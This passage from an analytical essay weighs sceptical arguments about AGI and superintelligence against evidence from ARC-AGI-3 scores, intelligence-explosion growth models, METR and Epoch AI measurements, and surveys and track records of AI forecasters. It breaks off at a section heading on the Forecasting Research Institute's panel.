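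The Standard harness is better for ranking models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including The Next Web's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the stricter conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting.

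The number of moves is perhaps more damaging to the sceptics' case than the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they won. Astra also wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. This looks like a world model, a plan and explicit symbols, which LeCun and Marcus say are missing, although nobody had built them in as separate parts. However, the test's worlds were tiny and completely predictable.

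In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life often lacks. Marcus denied that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September. Chollet's own laboratory is developing a symbolic alternative to deep learning, according to Envisioning's *Ghost Writer in the Machine*.

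### Right answers and wrong rules

A high score on such puzzles could still come from shortcuts. Mitchell's group has tested for this with ConceptARC, whose puzzles each depend on one idea, such as "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between people and the best models of the time. Two years later the gap in scores had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received the puzzles as tables of numbers, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%.

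The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary code numbers of their colours. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of people's rules. Still, the results are good evidence that scores alone exaggerated how well the models of early 2025 had understood the puzzles.

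With pictures, the error was in the opposite direction, as o3 often understood the rule but failed to draw the grid correctly. Even when it could run image-processing code, it got only 29% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models that anyone can download on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Marcus and Mitchell would expect this unreliability. On the other hand, if each grid were an independent 63% chance, a model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by what the solver had to do, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles looked very different.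 So these models do form abstractions, though not always the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. The models tested are also much weaker than Astra.

### When a success doesn't count

Sceptics can fairly say that text prediction alone did not produce these results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the leading entries in the 2025 contest proposed an answer, checked it and tried again until it worked. OpenAI attributes Astra to trial-and-reward training as well as to learning from text. Mitchell writes that ChatGPT and its rivals are "not simply language models". In July 2025 Marcus went further, arguing that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated his hybrid approach because they did better when they could run code.

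Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the sceptic said. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained "on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. Astra has had other training, so its success does not refute their claim. The reply also works against any proponent who claimed that bigger text predictors would be enough.

The defence that these additions count as new methods is weak for someone who predicted that the companies would stall. The companies took the same kind of network and added trial-and-reward training, which DeepMind had used for its Go program in 2016, and the ability to run ordinary software. If a few familiar additions are enough, the field did not need a breakthrough, even if the sceptics were right about text prediction. Counting every successful addition as a new method also makes the sceptics' claim about present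 methods impossible to disprove.

The Apple researchers give another reason for leaving tools out. They compare a model that uses them to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing understanding. The comparison is reasonable if the question is whether the model understands. But superintelligence is about performance, and using a computer doesn't make an engineer bad at her job.

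Chollet's record is the best of the five, because he published a test in advance and acknowledged the result when a machine did well on it. ARC Prize did not change its standard afterwards, though a critic might complain that Chollet wrote a harder test and then another. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet has also said he would be satisfied when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for machines.

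### What still goes wrong

The sceptics' account fits physical tasks best. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas that their operators have prepared, and no robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and do the washing-up as well as a teenager. This supports LeCun, although the difficulty may be partly that robots are expensive and that there is far less data about washing-up than there is text. A machine that outperformed people at all desk work but could not do such physical tasks would still be extraordinary, even though it would fall short of some definitions of superintelligence.

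Present models also learn little from experience after training. A new employee is usually more useful after six months, but a language model's parameters stay the same unless its developers train it again. LeCun counts the lack of lasting memory among the main defects of language models. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much memory can matter even within a single game, and how much developers can improve a model's performance by adding external memory. It is much less clear that notes and summaries can replace months of learning on the job.

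Some people trying to build superintelligence agree that their models learn poorly from limited experience. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing". Astra's efficiency at unfamiliar games is evidence that the gap has narrowed, but Astra was first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

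None of these failures shows how long a remedy will take. In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 would have been near the top of any list of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's newest model and 0.18% for Anthropic's, only months before Astra.

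## The view that progress will be slow and will not feed on itself

If AI systems do the research, the shortcomings of present models could be fixed much sooner. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines doing this work, as do many forecasts that put superintelligence only a few years away. Some sceptics accept that machines will one day do such research but still expect gradual progress. They argue that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, or that something other than intelligence will hold up the work.

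### The complexity brake and other early objections

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) in response to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and they expected none of these by 2045.

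Neuroscience is probably as hard as Allen and Greaves said, but developers built language models without waiting for it to advance. Allen and Greaves also claimed less than some of their followers do. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of online notes, they accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" and said only that it was very far off.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He denied only that this would lead to runaway growth in intelligence, and thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves. He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. But a mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would get much more done. Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should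 be a tipping point. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that reaching it may open unprecedented opportunities for quick development. One reason is that humans do AI research now, so a machine as good as they are would add to the research workforce.

Walsh puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and improving one's ability to do it. Most people find it easier to learn Portuguese than to become better at learning languages. In 2016 he pointed out that better speech recognition had never improved the learning algorithm behind it. That observation is weaker now, because the models that answer questions also write much of the code for training their successors, though writing code is not the same as having the ideas. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, noted that he had published similar arguments a year before Walsh but still leaned towards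 expecting an intelligence explosion.

Chollet, whose puzzles later became a standard test of AI, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that our environment, not our brains, is the bottleneck. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said it does not usually explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

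Chollet complains that proponents of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power over the environment. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds that this is a "good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". It also mentions how quickly Go programs had just improved. Go allows fast progress because a program can play millions of games on a computer, whereas drug research is slow because patients take months to recover or fail to. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers, but the computers are expensive and the larger experiments take weeks.

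### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most detailed case for this view. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that proponents expect afterwards. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is fast but not really an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

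Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs very strong evidence and that a curve which fits the past is not enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting growth to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. In the most famous example, computer chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that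 the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher, so AIs doing research would face it too.

He also expects bottlenecks. Suppose thinking and writing code take nine-tenths of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other tenth. If AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project would still take a tenth of its original time, so AI could speed it up at most tenfold. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but it allows a decade of progress in a year, which would be enough to worry a proponent.

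Thorstad's evidence from performance is weaker. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs. But chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Walsh had noticed more generally that growth which looks exponential on one scale is linear on another.

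Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers used Turing's success to support his proportionality thesis about machines that design better machines. Thorstad objects that Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is poor evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

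Thorstad makes the same kind of complaint about Bostrom, who treats the rate of progress in AI as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might fall after someone emulates a brain, because engineers could then simplify the emulation. Thorstad accepts that the early improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue.

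### What the dispute turns on

A small model makes the disagreement exact. Let R be the total amount of research up to now, and let the quality of AI, meaning how much research it does in a unit of time, be R^r. If AI does all the research, then

dR/dt = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times AI quality doubles when total research, R, doubles. R starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long the AI would need, at its starting pace, to match all earlier research.

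| r | Total research at time t | Time for AI quality to double, then double again, then again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2, then 4, then 8 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 each time |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.41, then 0.33, then 0.26 |

If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 2. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit would take effect before then, but the model does not determine where.

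Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. With r = 1.5, doubling R from 1 to 2 takes one unit of research, and doubling it again takes two. Progress still speeds up, because by then the AI works 2.8 times as fast. So Thorstad can be right that research productivity falls and still be wrong about the explosion, which depends on whether AI improves fast enough to make up for the extra work.

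The figures for computer chips fit poorly with the sceptics' view. Between 1971 and 2014 the density of chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If total research grew at roughly the same pace, r for chips was about 5. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that nobody should be surprised if it takes far more researchers to double a density that has already grown some 30 million times. The value of r for AI may differ, because chip research also needs factories and doubling the number of transistors does not double the quality of the AI that runs on them. But a steep rise in the number of researchers is not by itself evidence that r is below 1.

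The technology writer Ramez Naam has a better argument for a low r. In a passage quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. This seems to assume that the AI has to start from nothing, whereas real researchers build on what others have discovered. With that correction, Naam's square law matches the row with r = 0.5, in which progress slows but never goes backwards. He does not show that the law is true, and an r of 0.5 is a guess until somebody measures it.

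In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, tried to estimate r from the history of software. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over AI research completely but had no more chips than before. "Quality" here means efficiency, so a program that needs half the computing power for the same result counts as twice as good. They concluded that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate for r of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

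That range runs from a marked slowdown to explosive acceleration. Davidson and Houlden also let r fall as software approaches its limits, so progress in their model speeds up for a time but never becomes infinite. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. In a summary posted under the same title, they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

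Economists have begun to study the question in more detail. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues work through a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. A METR note by two of them, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), explains that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that METR wants to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

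### If the number of chips stays the same

The model so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and that takes computing power. Let C be the amount available for experiments, and let a be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the work is thinking:

dR/dt = (R^r)^a × C^(1 − a)

If C is fixed, an explosion requires r × a to be greater than 1. If r = 1.5, which gave an explosion before, and a = 0.5, the product is 0.75 and total research grows as (1 + t/4)⁴, which never reaches infinity. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, 1.2, a would have to be more than 0.83, so even a modest need for experiments would prevent an explosion.

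Even this formula may overestimate progress, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing computers without limit. A restaurant with one oven can hire more cooks, but once the oven is always full, another cook makes no difference. If AI research is like that, total research can grow at a constant rate at most, however clever the AI becomes.

There is some evidence that computing power holds software research back. The economist Tamay Besiroglu, quoted in a comment on Eth and Davidson's article, observes that software has improved at about the same rate as hardware, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and in other areas of software. One would expect this if computing power were the constraint, but also if the same investors had paid for both hardware and software.

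Proponents answer that better software lets experiments run with less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Good researchers also run fewer useless experiments, and they can learn a lot from small ones. But small experiments can be misleading, because some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones.

In practice the number of chips is not fixed. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, and with the same values of r and a, total research would settle into doubling every three and a half months. This growth would be fast, but exponential rather than explosive.

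### Chips, money and customers

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), by Tim Dettmers, is about how long the stock of chips can keep growing like this. Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen founded, and is known for methods for running large models on less hardware. (He has since said that an AI model produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation.) His main complaint is that people discuss superintelligence as if computation were abstract, when every calculation requires a machine to move information from one place to another.

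A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. Smaller transistors have made calculation very cheap but have helped much less with memory, which now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says that AI chips' performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on one-off improvements, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips in a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

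He concludes that linear progress now requires exponential spending, and that scaling can continue for only one or perhaps two more years. Spending figures partly support him. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would take them past $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of current US output. Spending will have to grow more slowly before then, and the stock of chips probably will too. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories also take years to build.

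This is a strong argument that scaling cannot continue at its recent pace for another decade. It is weaker as an argument against self-improvement, because software can improve without more chips. Dettmers's own work is an example. In 2024 he took a small model that could solve almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Correcting function names the model had slightly miscopied raised its score to 7%. Making sure it closed its commands properly raised the score to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%. He would presumably say that these were easy gains that would soon run out.

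Dettmers thinks they have nearly run out already. He considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to be so close to the physical optimum that a superintelligence could not improve it much, but he doesn't prove this. He also argues that human brains have reached their limit, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to supply a baby's larger brain as well as her own. That limit doesn't apply to data centres, and the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on far less power than today's machines use.

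The claim in his title also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which he thinks should include physical work. He expects robots to have limited effects because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. A machine that did all mental work but no physical work would not be AGI in his sense, although it could do AI research.

Finally, Dettmers thinks the speed of adoption, not capability, limits AI's effect on the economy. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%. Slow adoption would delay the economic effects of superintelligence and reduce the money available to build it. It would do less to slow an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are the first to use their own AI systems as researchers.

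### The measurements up to late 2026

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Both organisations are independent of the companies that make the models.

| Model | Date | METR's time horizon | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
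| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR then corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates by others are closer to four months. By any of these figures, the trend has become steeper. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the chart cannot show whether progress accelerated further in 2026, when the feedback should have become visible.

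Epoch AI's index doesn't have that problem yet, and it shows a different pattern. The best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024 and has since risen by about 15 points a year. Astra's score is roughly on this linear trend. This counts against Dettmers's suggestion in late 2025 that progress might be reaching a plateau. It also counts against the view that an explosion has already begun, although Walsh's point about scales also applies here, because a straight line on this index could be a steep curve on another measure.

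Neither measure shows what caused the faster progress. Over the same period, companies bought far more chips and began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Either change could have sped up progress without any help from AI systems doing AI research.

The most direct figures on feedback come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to supervising agents that write entire files. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that output per person had risen eightfold. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research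 intern", though by its own figures people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

An eightfold increase in code does not mean eight times as much progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This looks very much like one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. Anthropic likewise reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's November assessment suggests that this may be changing, but the low end of its range is almost no change.

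Independent tests of AI as a researcher are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the results suggest that engineering is no longer the main obstacle, and that the main obstacle may now be judging what to try and what a result means.

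Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He interprets the results as showing that OpenAI's models have stayed flat on real research tasks while improving at nearly everything else. If so, the companies have automated the easiest parts of research to automate, and the pace of progress will depend on the rest.

In the model, an explosion happens only if each round of AI research produces AI that shortens the next round. Even a confirmed doubling of pace would not be enough on its own. A laboratory that buys a faster microscope may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further. There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but very little yet about whether the speed-up keeps growing.

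### How to measure r

Estimating r requires a record of how much research people and machines did, and of what they achieved with a fixed amount of computing. One measure of that achievement is how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. If total research doubles and the computing needed falls to a quarter of what it was, r is 2. If the computing needed falls by only about 30%, r is 0.5.

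Nobody can easily tell from historical data whether researchers or chips produced the gains, because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. One critic of the post would rather study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data a model needs or whether it can learn on the job.

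A company with enough chips could test whether computing limits its research by giving comparable teams the same problem, then doubling the number of AI agents for some teams and the computing for experiments for others. If doubling the agents alone nearly doubled progress, *a* would be close to 1 and computing would not be the bottleneck. If it produced hardly any extra progress, an intelligence explosion through software alone would be very unlikely, whatever the value of *r*.

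The company would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because r could start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements ran out. Thorstad's objection to the example of Turing applies equally to a single good result in 2026. His case against the explosion would be seriously weakened if r × a stayed above 1 for several generations with computing held constant. Progress could still be rapid if r × a stayed below 1, but only while someone kept paying for more chips.

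## Predictions, surveys and motives on both sides

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would show whether advances in AI speed up AI research, so anyone who wants a date for superintelligence has to rely on forecasts. Sceptics and believers each point to the other side's bad forecasts and suspect the other side of believing what suits it.

### The enthusiasts' record

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

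In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is close enough to excite people even though the forecaster won't have to answer for the prediction for years.

Recent forecasts have been bolder. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Judging by the models' poor results on the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, he was wrong. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast runs until the end of 2027.

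These failed predictions are a good reason to expect superintelligence later than enthusiasts predict, but they don't support the claim that it is impossible. A computer did beat the world chess champion, as Simon and Newell predicted, although it took much longer than they expected.

### The sceptics' record

Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat him. Dreyfus fairly protested that he had described the programs of the day and had never said that none could improve. His broader criticism of AI held up well. AI researchers spent much of the next twenty years writing human expertise into programs as explicit rules, and the programs tended to fail in situations the rules didn't cover.

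Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a more instructive mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes be too bored with chess to play. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Hofstadter had misjudged which tasks need general intelligence, as other sceptics have since done with other tasks.

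The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to mark them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, went through the list again in the summer of 2026. These are some of the entries on AI, robots and cars:

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
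|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, by his count |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the market leader, was aiming for ten |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within some area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo appears to offer this, with remote human help |
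| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task, he says |
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018, so this is an achievement. But most of his predictions are of the form "not before", and these fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who predicted every January from 1958 to 1997 that no computer would become chess champion that year would have been right 39 times out of 40.

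Brooks also marks some of his own predictions generously. He counts language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning", although he explains in the same post that they consist of deep networks and admits he had no idea it would be language models. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like Waymo's, where something looks like what he said would take much longer but isn't quite what its makers promised. Waymo's staff can tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks has a point, but the category lets him decide afterwards what counts. To his credit, he allowed remote help when he marked the 50-cities prediction, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

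SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him most. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, which he puts at 38% growth a year. He is good at resisting hype but, like most people, less good at recognising when it is justified.

Brooks says that research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds and that people confuse them. Most of his dated predictions are about deploying machines in the physical world. I would trust him on household robots, but his record is much weaker evidence about software that does research in a data centre.

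### Etzioni's poll on superintelligence

Few surveys have asked about superintelligence by name. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the field's main scientific society, the AAAI, send one question to 193 of its fellows, who are mostly senior researchers. It quoted Bostrom's definition and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

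- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni reported this under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered the poll himself, choosing "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated that answer as a dismissal of the danger because he considered anything so distant "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also recalled that Lord Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear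 chain reaction.

Etzioni answered that his article had offered unique data, and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The data are still useful. Twenty senior researchers said "never", so this was a minority view in 2016 but not a fringe one, though some of them may have meant that people would choose not to build superintelligence. The fellows were right to expect no superintelligence within ten years.

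### How wording moves the dates

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2016 survey, 352 of the 1,634 people asked replied, according to Slate Star Codex. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the latest, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

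Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance of each outcome.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
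| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be close, but they are always at least 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people in the occupations group first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a machine doing a specific job, such as surgery, may well lead people to give a later date than just reading the words "every task".

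The forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave a year for each listed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each listed year. In 2023 the first group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while the second group's answers put that point 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year, and concludes that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

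Changes in wording don't explain why the forecasts moved, though, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same. The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years over the next year, during which ChatGPT was released. But of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, the 2023 respondents expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

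In the same series, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions once machines could do every task. The median answer in 2023 was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty. Yet the median respondent also gave an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion in under five years is broadly correct. These answers are hard to reconcile, and I suspect that many people considered each question separately.

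### Who answers

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. Such gaps can greatly affect the results. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, delegates to a conference on AGI were about twice as likely to reply as those surveyed overall, and they gave earlier dates.

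An extreme example comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which concerns the audience at a Harvard talk. Before the event, the median listener put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar at about 50%. AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 had said 5%. (By December 2024 their median was 10%.)

The result sceptics cite most often is from the AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics. According to AAAI (2025), 19% came from corporate research and about 20% were students. The result supports LeCun's view that the companies need new methods, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off.

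Many researchers apparently expect the new methods to arrive soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already existed or would exist within five years, so at least 18% said both. Only 3.9% said that AGI was impossible. The poll was small and run by a media outlet, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

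### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

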